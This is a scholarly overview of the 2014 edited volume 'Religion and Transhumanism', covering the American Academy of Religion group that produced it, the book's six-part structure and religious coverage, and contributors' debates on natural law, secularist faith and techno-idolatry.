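# Religion and Transhumanism: The Unknown Future of Human Enhancement (2014), edited by Calvin Mercer and Tracy J. Trothen

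## How religion scholars came to study transhumanism, 2005 to 2013

*Religion and Transhumanism: The Unknown Future of Human Enhancement* collects 24 chapters by scholars of religion, theologians, and a few philosophers and transhumanists on using technology to change human beings radically. Calvin Mercer of East Carolina University and Tracy J. Trothen of Queen's University in Canada edited it, and Praeger published it in November 2014.

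Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. The organised movement began in the late 1980s with the philosopher Max More, who chose the word "extropy", a counterpart to entropy, for the improvement and growth he wanted. The movement is small, and Mercer and Trothen report in *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions* (2020) that Humanity+, its leading secular organisation, has only a few thousand formal members. Transhumanists consider the desire behind it much older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the movement's founders, begins *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) with prehistoric burials.

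Some transhumanists mainly want medicine to keep repairing the body so that people no longer die of ageing. Others care more about improving intelligence, mood or strength. Both aims fall under human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond what restoring health requires. The boldest proposal is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Any of these changes, taken far enough, would produce a posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans but so different that it may no longer count as human.

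Religions have long had teachings on these matters. Theological anthropology is the study of what a human being is, especially in relation to God. Soteriology covers what people need saving from and how they are saved, and eschatology covers death, the end of history and what people may hope for beyond them. A transhumanist programme can conflict with a religion in any of these areas. Mercer and Trothen explain that in the monotheistic religions the basic human problem is estrangement from God through sin, which a longer life does not cure. In much of Hinduism the problem is ignorance, and the soul has many lives in which to overcome it, so one very long life has a different value. Mainstream Christian theologians also treat the person as a unity of body and soul and hope for the resurrection of the whole person. A mind running on a computer fits badly with that hope, but fits better with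 the popular belief that the soul can leave the body.

In *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"* (2011), a post on his blog Enhancing Theology, Ron Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, asked, "Religion promises but technology delivers, so who needs religion anymore?" He was concerned with where people place their hopes and whether technology teaches them to settle for too little, and he did not think the answer depended on whether the technology would work.

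### Oxford, Toronto and a journal issue

Transhumanists and theologians began to talk in 2003, when members of a summer seminar in Oxford on Christianity and the sciences invited Bostrom, then president of the World Transhumanist Association, to an informal discussion. A workshop in Oxford and a one-day conference in Toronto followed in the summer of 2004. Campbell and Walker (2005) tell this history in *Religion and Transhumanism*, their introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal close to the transhumanist movement. They acknowledge that the Toronto meeting ended badly, with several transhumanists using the closing discussion to consider how to manipulate believers out of their ignorance and so increase the movement's numbers.

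The issue itself was friendlier in tone. Mark Walker, a philosopher and one of its two editors, argued that a person can consistently be both religious and transhumanist. Many believers call themselves children of God, he reasoned, and since children grow up to be like their parents, technology could be one way for believers to grow up. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge predicted instead that all but the most secularised religions would call transhumanism sacrilege, because it threatens the churches' monopoly. Campbell and Walker admitted that their contributors had written almost exclusively about Christianity, and attributed this to the papers they had received.

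Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher at Millsaps College, gave scholars of religion the most direct reason of any contributor to take an interest. *Transcending the Animal* (Hopkins, 2005) starts from what he calls the "animal account", which holds that human beings are nothing more than moderately clever, mortal animals in an evolutionary process without any purpose. Some secular humanists are content with that, but most people are not. Hopkins says that some of the discontented cope, and some hope for more without being sure of it. The rest try to get beyond the animal state through doctrine and moral codes, through meditation and prayer, or through bodily disciplines such as yoga and chanting. He puts transhumanists in this last group because they mostly accept the animal account as correct science but want to get beyond the animal state, and technology is their bodily discipline. On this view,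 believers and transhumanists have more in common with each other than either group has with contented humanists.

Hopkins did not conclude that transhumanism is a religion. He argued that passionate talk of immortality proves little, and that a definition of religion loose enough to include it would leave no way to tell a Christian from a Red Sox fan. Transhumanism has no god and offers no answer about the ultimate purpose of life. A person can still pursue enhancement for religious ends, as someone else might use prayer. Hopkins expected the main dispute to be about method. Christians who think of salvation as God's gift would see any attempt to build it as pride, and he predicted many references to the Tower of Babel. He traced this dispute to a disagreement about nature. People who think nature shows how things ought to be, whether Roman Catholics or atheist environmentalists, will object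 to altering it, while those who see it as only the current state of affairs will ask how to improve it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "transcendence", which Hopkins deliberately leaves loosely defined. A believer can reply that a very long and very clever life is entirely different from meeting God, not a lesser version of it, so the two sides share a desire in name only. Hopkins anticipated this objection and answered that anyone who disputes which transcendence is genuine has already granted that both sides seek one. That seems right about motives, but it will not persuade a theologian whose concern is what people seek and from whom they receive it.

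### A place in the American Academy of Religion

Mercer came to transhumanism through life extension. For two years he ran "wildcard" sessions on life extension at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, the main North American society of religion scholars. He brought in Aubrey de Grey, a biogerontologist who campaigns against ageing, to summarise the science before the religion papers began. Sonia Arrison's TechNewsWorld column *Radical Life Extension and Religious Evolution* describes one of these sessions, held in San Diego. De Grey said there was a 50 percent chance that within 25 to 30 years medicine would be able to keep repairing people indefinitely. Shawn Arthur said that Daoists had sought long life for more than 3,000 years but would reject the scientific route because it unbalances *chi*, the natural energy. The Catholic speaker, Paul Neskan, feared that people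 would put off preparing for the afterlife until it was too late. Derek Maher thought Buddhists could welcome the extra years as time to attain wisdom. Cole-Turner was pleased by the prospect of competition because it would force religious authorities to say what they mean by immortality.

Maher and Mercer later edited *Religion and the Implications of Radical Life Extension* (2009). Its contributors included Cole-Turner and Amy Michelle DeBaets, who both also wrote for the 2014 book.

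By then the subject had a permanent place on the programme. Mercer writes in his university profile that he founded the group, which is now called "Human Enhancement and Transhumanism". The Academy created it as the "Transhumanism and Religion" consultation, and Nanowerk published the first invitation, *Call for papers on transhumanism and religion* (2008), that January. The organisers particularly wanted papers that would identify and evaluate the religious beliefs implicit in transhumanist claims. They asked about the "operative notions of anthropology, soteriology, and eschatology" in the quest for enhancement. Mercer presented *Transhumanism and Religion: Framing the Discussion* (2008) at the annual meeting in November.

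For the second year, the organisers added a line encouraging proposals about all religious traditions, and the American Academy of Religion's call (2009) was open to non-members. Mercer sent it well beyond the Academy, and it reached extropy-chat, an email list for transhumanists. Judging by Mercer's reply, *H+ & religion call for papers* (2009), people on the list were wary and wondered whether the scholars had an agenda and whether fundamentalists were behind the session. They also discussed attending as a "quiet infiltrator" and whether a paper predicting that transhumanism would end religion could get a fair hearing.

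Mercer replied that the Academy was a scholarly society that studied religion by critical methods, such as historical and literary ones, and had many atheist and agnostic members. His steering committee, he said, had "no agenda for or against H+" (transhumanism), and its members disagreed among themselves. The end-of-religion paper would go through blind review like any other. The infiltrator, a fundamentalist turned atheist, would be most welcome but would have trouble finding a fundamentalist at the meeting. Mercer did acknowledge one aim, which was for the conversation to spread among scholars and eventually among faith communities, without a bias against science.

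In May he posted the abstracts of the five accepted papers to the same list, in *Religion Conference* (2009), and they support what he had said fairly well. Jeffrey Bishop of Vanderbilt University was hostile to transhumanism. Drawing on Heidegger, he argued that it continues an old Western metaphysics in which the world is matter for a will to manage, and that technology is never the neutral tool it seems.

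M. Dominic Eggert, also of Vanderbilt, took the opposite view, and went further than many transhumanists would. He disputed Robert Nozick's argument about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any experience. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse it because they want to live a life, not just feel as if they are living one. Eggert replied that nobody can be so confident of telling reality from a simulation. He argued that consistent libertarians should want to become "virtual gods" with complete control over what they experience, because natural laws can oppress people as human laws do.

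The other three speakers took intermediate positions. Brian Green of the Graduate Theological Union asked whether Aristotle would be a transhumanist. Green thought Aristotle would approve of helping people become more virtuous, but not necessarily of mind uploading or life without a body. Stephen Garner of the University of Auckland interpreted the biblical idea that humans bear God's image as a kind of hybridity, and used it to think about cyborgs. Robert Ross, also of the Graduate Theological Union, came closest to the organisers' question. He examined the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity", at which accelerating technology carries humans past their biological limits. He found in it an anthropology (human nature is incomplete and needs perfecting), an eschatology (the singularity itself) and an idea of transcendence in which human purposes give the universe its meaning.

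So the committee had kept its promise of varied views. The appeal for all religious traditions to be represented was less successful, since none of the five abstracts deals with a religion outside the Jewish and Christian traditions.

### From San Francisco to the book

The wording of the calls changed over the next few years. In 2008 and 2009 the organisers had assumed that transhumanism rests on hidden religious beliefs. In the American Academy of Religion's *Transhumanism and religion call for papers* (2011), they asked about beliefs that "might" underlie it, and whether it involves notions of anthropology, soteriology and eschatology at all. That is a fairer question to put to a movement that mostly calls itself secular. They also invited papers on how transhumanism challenges religions to develop their own ideas of the human future. They now welcomed feminist analyses, and in the mission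 statement they said they hoped to hear Asian and feminist perspectives.

In 2012 the consultation became a "Group", and the *AAR Call for Papers on Transhumanism and Religion* for that year's American Academy of Religion meeting in Chicago included a new request for original research. For the 2013 meeting in Baltimore, the organisers broadened the search from implicit beliefs to practices and values. The 2013 call listed "anthropology, soteriology, ethics, and eschatology", of which ethics was new. All four terms appear in the section headings of the 2014 book.

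Several of the future authors attended the November 2011 meeting in San Francisco. Cole-Turner's collection *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, which Georgetown University Press had published in September, was first displayed there. Its twelve contributors wrote as Christian theologians. Most were critical of transhumanism, though many sympathised with transhumanists' refusal to accept human limits.

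Kyle Hubbard, reviewing *Transhumanism and Transcendence* for Christian Scholar's Review, admired the range of theologians it drew on, from Athanasius to Karl Barth. He found the book's critics of transhumanism agreeing that transhumanists undervalue the body, expect to engineer a future that Christians await from God, and treat defeating death as the purpose of life. Gerald McKenny's essay, one of Hubbard's favorites, contains a possible answer to Hopkins. McKenny argued that Christians share the wish to overcome human vulnerability but can receive freedom from it as a gift from God only through their natural human capacities.

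Hubbard also thought newcomers needed a fuller explanation of transhumanism than Cole-Turner's introduction gave, and a better reason to care about so small a movement. He found recent mainstream Catholic theology almost absent from the book, although three modern popes had written a good deal about technology. Two of the essays most open to enhancement did not persuade him, though he allowed that this might reflect his own biases. He thought Michael Burdett had tried to show a Christian tradition of technological hope from three unconnected figures: Francis Bacon, the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In his view, Karen Lebacqz had gone from the raising of Lazarus to endorsing enhancement without making the ethical argument needed in between.

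Seven of the twelve, including Burdett and Cole-Turner, wrote for Mercer and Trothen's book three years later. That book also has two chapters with "Catholic" in the title.

The group met on November 19. In *Studying Transhumanism and Religion* (2011), also on Enhancing Theology, Cole-Turner had listed the four planned papers, by Green, Burdett, DeBaets and Abbas Rattani. Rattani's was on cosmetic neurology and suffering. Green, Burdett and DeBaets all have chapters in the 2014 book, as does Garner from the 2009 session. Logos Bible Software's page for *Religion and Transhumanism* lists the chapter titles, which can be compared with those of the papers.

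| Author | Paper at the Academy | Chapter in the 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Green | "Would Aristotle Be a Transhumanist?" (2009); "Could Transhumanism Change Natural Law?" (2011) | "Transhumanism and Catholic Natural Law: Changing Human Nature and Changing Moral Norms" |
| Stephen Garner | "Image-bearing Cyborgs?" (2009) | "Christian Theology and Transhumanism: The 'Created Co-creator' and Bioethical Principles" |
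| Michael Burdett | "New Jerusalem or the Tower of Babel?" (2011) | "The Religion of Technology: Transhumanism and the Myth of Progress" |
| Amy Michelle DeBaets | "The Transhuman Mystique: Feminism and the Discourses of Democratic Transhumanism" (2011) | "Rapture of the Geeks: Singularitarianism, Feminism, and the Yearning for Transcendence" |

Green's second paper and his chapter are clearly about the same question, whether the moral norms that reason draws from human nature (natural law, in Catholic ethics) would change if technology changed that nature. The other pairs are less closely related. Burdett's paper was about visions of the future in Kurzweil, Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, and his chapter title points to the wider idea of progress. DeBaets kept her feminist approach but moved from democratic transhumanists, who want public oversight of enhancement and fair access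 to it, to singularitarians, who look forward to Kurzweil's singularity. Garner had moved from cyborgs to bioethics, and in between wrote an essay called "The Hopeful Cyborg" for Cole-Turner's collection.

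## How the 2014 book was organised and what its editors asked

According to the bookseller Schweitzer, Praeger published the book on 17 November 2014, five days before the American Academy of Religion met in San Diego. Its copyright date is 2015, so scholars cite it under either year. East Carolina University's library lists 14 pages of front matter and 452 numbered pages, including a 32-page bibliography for the whole volume. Schweitzer lists 472 pages, probably because it counts the front matter and some blank pages.

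The book once had a different title. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, listed Sandberg (2014), *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life*, as a chapter in "Transhumanism and Religion: Moving into an Unknown Future", with Trothen's name ahead of Mercer's. The finished book lists Mercer first, though Trothen notes in her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) that this does not make her the second editor. She joined the steering committee of the Academy's transhumanism group in 2011 and became its co-chair in 2012. She and Mercer were therefore helping to run the group from which several of their authors came.

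The contents list has 24 chapters by 25 authors, because Steven Benko and Amelia Hruby wrote one together. Mercer wrote only the introduction, which brings the total number of contributors to 26. Trothen wrote the conclusion and a chapter on sport. The Queen's University announcement gives 24 authors, presumably counting one per chapter.

### The six sections

The editors begin with what it means to be human. The opening chapter, by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, is about the meaning of life. The other two chapters on the subject propose a Christian anthropology with room for transhumanism and discuss gender and "friendly" artificial intelligence. The Academy's group was working on the same subject in 2014, in a joint session with the Christian Systematic Theology Section. In their call for papers, the organisers described theological anthropology as covering the "constitution of, calling,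 purpose, or destiny of humanity".

The next heading, "Salvation Now and Forever", covers soteriology, and the question is whether technology could bring about any part of salvation. The word "Now" widens salvation to include relief from illness and hardship as well as eternal life. Joseph Wolyniak's title, for instance, includes the phrase "material salvation". Hopkins raises a difficulty about who would be saved, in a chapter subtitled "Saving You versus Saving You".

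In the eschatology section, the editors ask "For What Do We Hope?" Its five chapters range from the idea of progress to very long lives and the singularity. The five chapters in the ethics section deal with what people may do to themselves and how much risk they should accept. One chapter compares two rules for risky technology. Under the precautionary principle, people hold back from a technology until they have good reason to think it safe, while under the proactionary principle they also weigh what they would lose by holding back.

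"Body Matters" is about whether a human life needs a body of flesh. Some of its chapters discuss second-century disputes about Christ's body and the incarnation, the doctrine that God became human. Cory Labrecque's Catholic chapter is on "morphological freedom", the right that some transhumanists claim to alter their own bodies as they like. Sandberg, who advocated the idea in a 2001 essay, also contributed to the book. Labrecque's phrase "Rebellion against Human Bodiliness" suggests that he is critical of it.

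The last section, "Corporeal Diversity and Religious Experience", is the least unified. Its chapters cover enhanced athletes, spiritual enhancement, and whether believers will find transhumanism uncanny. They are more about how enhancement would affect religious feeling and practice than about doctrine.

### Christian categories for a mostly secular movement

The first four sections take their subjects from the group's 2013 call, with ethics moved to the end. The organisers had asked only whether such notions were at work in transhumanism. The editors use the four terms to organise the whole book, including the chapters on religious teaching, an arrangement that presupposes an answer to the question the call had left open.

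In the 2015 call for papers, the organisers added "embodiment" to the group's four terms. This brought the list closer to the book, which had appeared a few months earlier with a section on the body. Donald Braxton, who wrote a chapter in the book's last section, was also organising a possible joint session called "Can we now hack the religious mind?" The same people were involved in the group and the book, so it is hard to say which influenced the other.

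The transhumanist claim that ageing is a disease that medicine should cure illustrates the four terms. Its anthropology is that human beings are organisms whose limits are accidents of evolution. Its soteriology is that technology rescues people from frailty and death. Its eschatology is the hoped-for posthuman life with no fixed end. Its ethics covers how people should act in the meantime.

Transhumanists tend to present their programme as applied science. Asking theological questions about it is useful because they bring out judgements that science cannot supply, such as whether death is the main thing wrong with human life. Scholars were still working this way ten years later. Baggot (2024), in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, accepts that the movement is largely secular but argues that it borrows heavily from Christian orthodoxy and Christian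 heresies. He traces the roots of its soteriology and eschatology and criticises its underlying anthropology. If he is right, Christian terms fit transhumanism because transhumanists inherited Christian ideas.

The terms would also fit many other things. Public health and most political programmes have a diagnosis, a remedy and a better future in view. A scholar who looks for a doctrine of salvation in a secular movement will probably find one, so finding one is weak evidence that the movement is religious. In 2005, Hopkins had made much the same complaint about loose definitions of religion.

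Mercer's own work shows that someone can use Christian categories without rejecting transhumanism. In *Bodies and Persons*, published in March 2015, he argued that Christian theology should be more open to transhumanism than the theologian Ted Peters had been. Christians hope for the resurrection of the body, he wrote, whereas radical transhumanists want intelligence without a body. But an uploaded mind or a superintelligence could act through a robotic or virtual body, so it would have a body of some kind. Mercer asked why God's promise should not apply to it if it were also a person.

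The weak point in this argument is the step from having a body to having the right one. A theologian who thinks that resurrection restores the particular person who died can reply that a robot running a copy of that person's mind does not have the dead person's body. Even so, Mercer had used eschatology to include posthumans, whereas other theologians have used it to exclude them.

The book's headings fit religions other than Christianity unevenly. Theological anthropology assumes a God, but Buddhists typically deny both a creator and a permanent self. A doctrine of final things makes most sense if history runs once, towards an end, and it means something different in a religion that teaches rebirth. Jewish and Muslim scholars often treat new medical technology as a matter of religious law, and the book's closest heading for that is ethics.

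The two East Asian chapters illustrate the strain. Geoffrey Redmond's chapter on extreme longevity in the three Chinese traditions is in the eschatology section. Yet the Daoist search for long life is largely about staying in this world, so it is not obviously a hope about final things. Heup Young Kim's "Cyborg, Sage, and Saint" is under soteriology, but in Confucian thought people become sages by cultivating themselves, so the chapter could just as well go under ethics or anthropology.

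Still, the obvious alternative, a separate section for "other religions", would probably have been worse, because it would have left the main discussion almost entirely to Christians. The editors also softened the technical terms with plain subtitles, and people of any religion or none can ask what they hope for. The vocabulary isn't used only by Christian theologians, either. Hughes (2007), a sociologist and transhumanist, wrote that many religious transhumanists find enhancement consistent with their "metaphysics, soteriologies and eschatologies". He expected believers in all the world's faiths to work the technologies into their theologies.

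### What the editors wanted to find out

Mercer called his introduction "Making the Unknown Known", and Trothen gave her conclusion the more cautious subtitle "Glimpsing the Future of Human Enhancement". Praeger's description of the book and the section headings together outline the editors' aims. The description is sales copy, but it seems to come at least partly from the editors. Its definition of transhumanism closely follows the mission statement of the Academy's group, for which Mercer was the contact, as does its claim that widespread enhancement would "arguably have a more radical impact on humankind than any other development in history".

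Logos Bible Software prints the description with four aims:

- to introduce some of the hardest issues for the future of the human race
- to examine the questions scholars were already asking about transhumanism
- to ask new ones about enhancement and religion
- to explore what it means to be human as technology changes the world

None of these is to defend or condemn transhumanism, which is consistent with Mercer telling transhumanists in 2009 that the group had no agenda.

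The description's more specific questions include how "immortality" or extreme longevity would change religious beliefs and practices, and how drugs might enhance spiritual experience. Both are about how technology may affect religion rather than whether enhancement is religiously permissible. The description also includes a question about justice, which is whether everyone will have access to posthuman technologies or a superior "post-human race" will come to dominate the species. No chapter title mentions inequality or fair access.

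The description unhelpfully treats "transhumanism" and "human enhancement" as two names for the same movement, as the group's mission statement had done. But a student who takes a stimulant before an exam is using enhancement without belonging to any movement. A church could accept the stimulant and still reject the hope of escaping death by technology, and that position would be hard to state if the two terms meant the same thing.

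Theologians and scholars of religion wrote most of the book. But Sandberg clearly represents the transhumanist side, more so than any other contributor. Hopkins is a philosopher, and Hannah Scheidt approaches mind uploading through phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. The description also presents the book as a "dialogue" between transhumanism and religion, though "response" seems more accurate. Peters used that word in an endorsement quoted by Queen's University, calling the book the "most comprehensive theological response" to transhumanism so far.

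### Which religions appear

Fourteen of the 24 chapter titles name no religious tradition. Seven of the other ten name Christianity or one of its branches or doctrines, and two of those seven are explicitly Catholic.

| Section | Chapters | Traditions in the chapter titles |
|---|---|---|
| Theological anthropology | 3 | Christianity (1) |
| Soteriology | 4 | Christianity (1), an East Asian theological setting (1) |
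| Eschatology | 5 | Judaism (1), the three Chinese traditions (1) |
| Ethics | 5 | Christianity (2, one of them Catholic) |
| Body matters | 4 | Christianity (3, one of them Catholic) |
| Corporeal diversity and religious experience | 3 | None |

Christianity has a large majority of the chapter titles that name a tradition, but under a third of all the titles. The smaller share understates its place in the book, because some Christian theologians chose titles that do not mention Christianity, such as Cole-Turner's "Spiritual Enhancement". Kim, who wrote the chapter on an East Asian setting, is also a Christian theologian. Christianity is the only religion named in the British Library's subject headings for the book.

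No title mentions Islam or Hinduism. Buddhism appears only with Confucianism and Daoism, as one of the three Chinese traditions, although Hughes had singled it out as especially compatible with transhumanism because it emphasises human agency and progress towards a transcendent state. No title mentions Latter-day Saints either, even though the Mormon Transhumanist Association had reposted the Academy group's calls on its website.

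The editors' backgrounds probably explain part of this. According to the International Society for Science and Religion, Mercer trained in biblical criticism and published in it for many years before turning to enhancement. Trothen has a doctorate in ethics from a Toronto theological college, served as a minister in the United Church of Canada, and spent five years in spiritual care at a children's hospital. The editors also had few authors to choose from. According to a Reading Religion review of their 2021 textbook, most religious reflection on human enhancement has come from Christian perspectives. The group's appeals for papers on other traditions could have only a limited effect while few specialists in those traditions were working on the subject.

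The imbalance is greatest in the section on the body, where three of the four titles are Christian and the other names no religion. Mercer and Derek Maher had edited a whole book on that subject, *Transhumanism and the Body: The World Religions Speak* (Mercer and Maher, 2014), which Palgrave Macmillan published two months earlier.

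## What the contributors argued

Catholic natural law relies on human nature as a guide, so a technology that changed human nature would seem to undermine it. Brian Green takes up this problem in his chapter and divides it into six questions:

1. Does human nature have any bearing on morality?
2. Can it change?
3. If it did, how could anyone tell?
4. Could culture take over from biology as the way humans evolve?
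5. What part would nature play, and what part the will, in the lives of transhumans?
6. Could ethics keep pace with a nature that keeps changing, and what would such an ethics look like?

### Natural law for a changed nature

Green starts from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who developed Aristotle's ideas in a Christian setting. Aquinas held that action follows being, so anyone who knows what a thing is knows something about how it should act. He thought that human beings are inclined to survive, reproduce, educate the young, live in society and seek the truth, and that moral norms come from reasoning about these inclinations. The inclination to educate the young, for instance, supports a duty to teach one's children.

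Green also takes from Aquinas a distinction between two layers of human nature. First nature is the biology that all people share, and second nature is what culture and individual habit add to it. Crouch (2024), in *Transhumanism within the Natural Law*, explains that for Green, people could once change only second nature, but technology now lets them reshape first nature too. Green sees a sign of this by reversing Aquinas's principle that action follows being. If people can do far more than their ancestors could, their being may have changed as well. The reversed principle is weaker than the original, since a pilot can do something no medieval farmer could, but few people would say the pilot has a different nature.

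The chapter's other main influence is Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher who argued that ethics has to be updated as the scope of human action grows. Green also takes from Jonas the more unsettling idea that humans are heading towards "pure potency". In Aristotle's terms, that is the condition of something that could become anything because it is not yet anything in particular.

Green's conclusion depends on separating the method of natural law from the norms it produces. The method is to find out what a being is and reason from there to how it should act. It works for any being that has a nature, but the norms change with the nature. Green imagines beings who copy themselves electronically and so have no need to reproduce biologically or to educate anyone. He asks whether it would be evil for them to lack the inclination to do these things, or whether the inclination would just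 be unnecessary. Survival and the search for truth might be all they still had in common with ordinary humans. He expects moral norms to become either stricter or different in ways that are hard to anticipate. The expectation of stricter norms presumably reflects Jonas's influence, since people with more power can do more damage.

An invented example shows how one method could lead to either result. Suppose a natural law thinker defends lifelong marriage on two grounds: children need about twenty years of care, and spouses need each other in old age. If people stayed healthy for 500 years, a couple who married at 30 and spent the next 20 years raising children would have another 450 years together. One person might conclude from these grounds that a marriage may end when the children have grown up, which would be a new norm. Another might argue for a stricter norm, that nobody should make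 so serious a promise as a 470-year marriage before the age of 100. It would be hard to choose between them without knowing what such long lives are like. A Catholic would add that marriage is also a sacrament, so its permanence does not rest on natural reasoning alone.

In *Transhumanism and Roman Catholicism*, Green (2015) calls it a myth that the Church opposes life extension or human genetic manipulation. He considers four other tensions more serious, arguing that material immortality is highly improbable, transhuman omnipotence is impossible, enhancement could worsen injustice and inequality, and utopianism is extremely dangerous.

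Green argues that natural law works only if people can know a creature's entelechy, its built-in purpose. Posthumans who could remake themselves whenever they liked might have no stable purpose to discover, and their ethics would then have to come from their wills. In that case, he suggests, Kantian or utilitarian ethics might suit them better, because habit and nature would count for less in their lives. He still concludes that natural law remains very useful, though with some difficulties.

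He later gave a more guarded summary of what seems to be this chapter. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 12* (2023), an interview with Ted Peters, he said that whether natural law would change depends on one's theory of human nature and on whether one treats mental attributes, bodily attributes, both or neither as normative. He called this answer "somewhat unsatisfying", and it leaves a lot open. If only reason counts, an uploaded mind might keep most of the old norms, but if the body counts too, it would lose many of them.

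### Is Green too pessimistic?

Daniel Crouch, of Baylor University, agrees with Green that human nature can change and that some norms would change with it, but he objects that Green gives up on natural law too easily. He cites only one text by Green, the 2014 chapter.

Green left open whether transhumans would live together. Crouch objects that a being who can survive alone may still be worse off alone, because any rational creature, whatever its body is made of, needs others to love, support and correct it. This is a good point, and it shows that Green sometimes confuses what a being needs to survive with what is good for it.

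Crouch's deeper objection is that Green treats a purpose as something each nature carries inside it, so that a new nature might lack one. He notes that Green hardly mentions God in his account of purposes. Crouch argues that for Aquinas, God directs all of creation towards himself, and the purposes of particular creatures are like branches of one tree. Everything that exists shares a large branch, the purpose of preserving its own being, and rational creatures share a smaller one, the desire to live in society. A posthuman would also be somewhere on the tree, so some way of living would always suit it.

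If Crouch is right, posthumans will always have a purpose, which answers one of Green's worries. But Green also worried about whether people could know what that purpose was, and people cannot tell from a tree with God as its trunk which branch a new creature is on. Crouch's defence also relies on more theology than Green's version of natural law, which will make it less useful in arguments with people who do not share his faith.

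Crouch considers synthetic blood and has little trouble approving a kind that fights common diseases, but he is much less sure about a kind that stops ageing. People naturally want to preserve life, yet procreation, education and the need for others all assume that one generation gives way to the next. Christian tradition does not settle the matter for him, because some Christians see death as a beautiful part of the human condition and others see it as an enemy to defeat. He leaves the question open. This is close to Green's prediction that the new norms would be hard to anticipate.

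Crouch supports his argument by quoting a 2003 essay by Celia Deane-Drummond, the theologian who wrote this book's chapter on "creatureliness". In the essay, she argued that doing good means fulfilling one's inclinations through the virtues, not simply following them. On this view, a change in the inclinations matters less than Green fears, because people always needed prudence to decide what to do about them.

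*Thomas Aquinas: Teacher of Transhumanity?* offers a simpler answer than Green or Crouch. It argues that enhancement will not destroy human nature, so people with enhanced abilities will still be fully human and current moral categories will apply to them just as well. This is plausible for drugs and implants, but much less so for Green's self-copying electronic beings.

Neither Green nor Crouch endorses the transhumanist movement. Crouch uses the word "transhumanism" mainly for radical enhancement technology, and he considers the movement's wish for complete control irreconcilable with the Christian idea of grace. Green told Peters that he supports technological progress but rejects transhumanism. He thinks transhumanists contradict themselves by considering human beings defective yet wise enough to design something better. He also fears that people who believe in a perfect future can justify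 any evil in pursuit of it, and says he has heard some transhumanists argue for government-enforced eugenics.

### A secularist faith

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, wrote the book's chapter on Judaism, utopianism and eschatology. She had already made her general case, that transhumanism is a hybrid of the secular and the religious, in a 2012 article on transhumanism as a secularist faith. She argued that transhumanists give a secular form to religious hopes such as perfection and eternal life, and that their expectation that technology will save people is itself religious.

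Tirosh-Samuelson draws some of her evidence from history. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the word "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1957, had published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier. He wanted human beings to take control of their own evolution and readily used words such as "destiny" and "the sacred". He also supported eugenics long after most people had abandoned it, and she thinks transhumanists have more in common with that movement than they like to admit.

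In the rest, she compares transhumanism with religions as they exist today. She finds that it has authoritative texts, leaders, a moral vision and an account of where history is going. She also draws on the concept of a new religious movement, the scholarly term for a recent religious group outside the long-established traditions. Such groups often form around a charismatic leader who claims special knowledge, and she thinks Ray Kurzweil fits the description. He has speculated about using technology to resurrect his father. The main difference from the older religions is that transhumanists expect to bring about the end of the present world by human effort, without God.

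From this she concludes that transhumanism functions as a secularised religion. Hopkins's 2005 complaint about loose definitions of religion applies here too. The comparison with religion is stronger for Kurzweil's followers than for people who want better medicine for old age. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász argue for treating transhumanism as a religion, without the qualification "secular". They follow the psychologist William James in looking for religion in experiences that shape a person's identity, such as a feeling of transcendence or access to hidden knowledge. An advantage of their approach is that one could test it by asking transhumanists what they have experienced.

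Tirosh-Samuelson's objections to transhumanism draw partly on Judaism, as she explains in *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (Patheos, 2023), another interview with Peters. She stresses that this is her own understanding of a tradition in which people disagree about nearly everything. In her account, Judaism rests on a covenant between God and human beings who have bodies, and the hope of resurrection includes the body. She holds that Jews should imitate God but not try to be God. She also thinks people approach perfection through their relationships but never reach it, so technology could not provide it.

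She calls transhumanism "techno-idolatry" because its supporters venerate things humans have made and the people who make them. She accepts that technology has improved human life and will continue to do so, but she rejects the "crusade against death". She says mortality is part of being human and the reason living rightly matters. She also predicts that much longer lives would bring more war, boredom and emptiness, but she offers little evidence for this in the interview.

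### One movement or many?

Michael Sherbert, of Queen's University in Canada, disputes both Tirosh-Samuelson's picture of transhumanism and the charge of idolatry. Sherbert (2025), in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*, points out that she has written that the movement is too diverse and fast-changing to generalise about easily. She nevertheless treats its strands as united by one goal, the passage from biological humans to mechanical posthumans. According to Sherbert, she admits that she may be imposing this unity but thinks it necessary for understanding the movement's cultural importance.

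Her 2012 article supports his complaint, but she was more careful than he suggests. She separates transhumanists who want enhancement now from those who look forward to immortality in computers. She calls the first group straightforwardly secular and finds the religious themes in the second. But by the end she is writing about transhumanism as a whole. The charge of idolatry hardly applies to someone in the first group who wants gene therapy to slow ageing.

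Sherbert's main argument is that she confuses an idol with a fetish. An idol takes the place of God. A fetish, in the sense he draws from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, is a made object that connects people to something beyond it without being presented as that thing. His Jewish examples are the shofar, a ram's horn blown on holy days, and tefillin, small boxes of scripture worn during prayer. He thinks brain-computer interfaces and artificial intelligence can work in a similar way for transhumanists, as unfinished extensions of human ability whose meaning stays open. He adds that many transhumanists who write about becoming gods use "God" as a metaphor.

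Derrida's distinction helps answer a literal charge of idol worship, but it is less useful against the charge that people are placing their hope in the wrong thing. A Jew who blows the shofar can say what it points to, but a transhumanist who treats every device as provisional may still expect technology in general to defeat death, and Tirosh-Samuelson was criticizing that expectation. She is also less interested in distant promises than in what technology companies are doing to people now, such as turning their lives into data to sell, which the distinction doesn't address.

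Sherbert is closer to her than his criticism suggests. His dissertation (2024) also makes a claim about transhumanism as a whole, describing it as a survival of Christian ideology presented in secular and scientific terms. The religious structures he finds in it include the elimination of death and the belief that humans are like God.

### Who would be saved, and from what?

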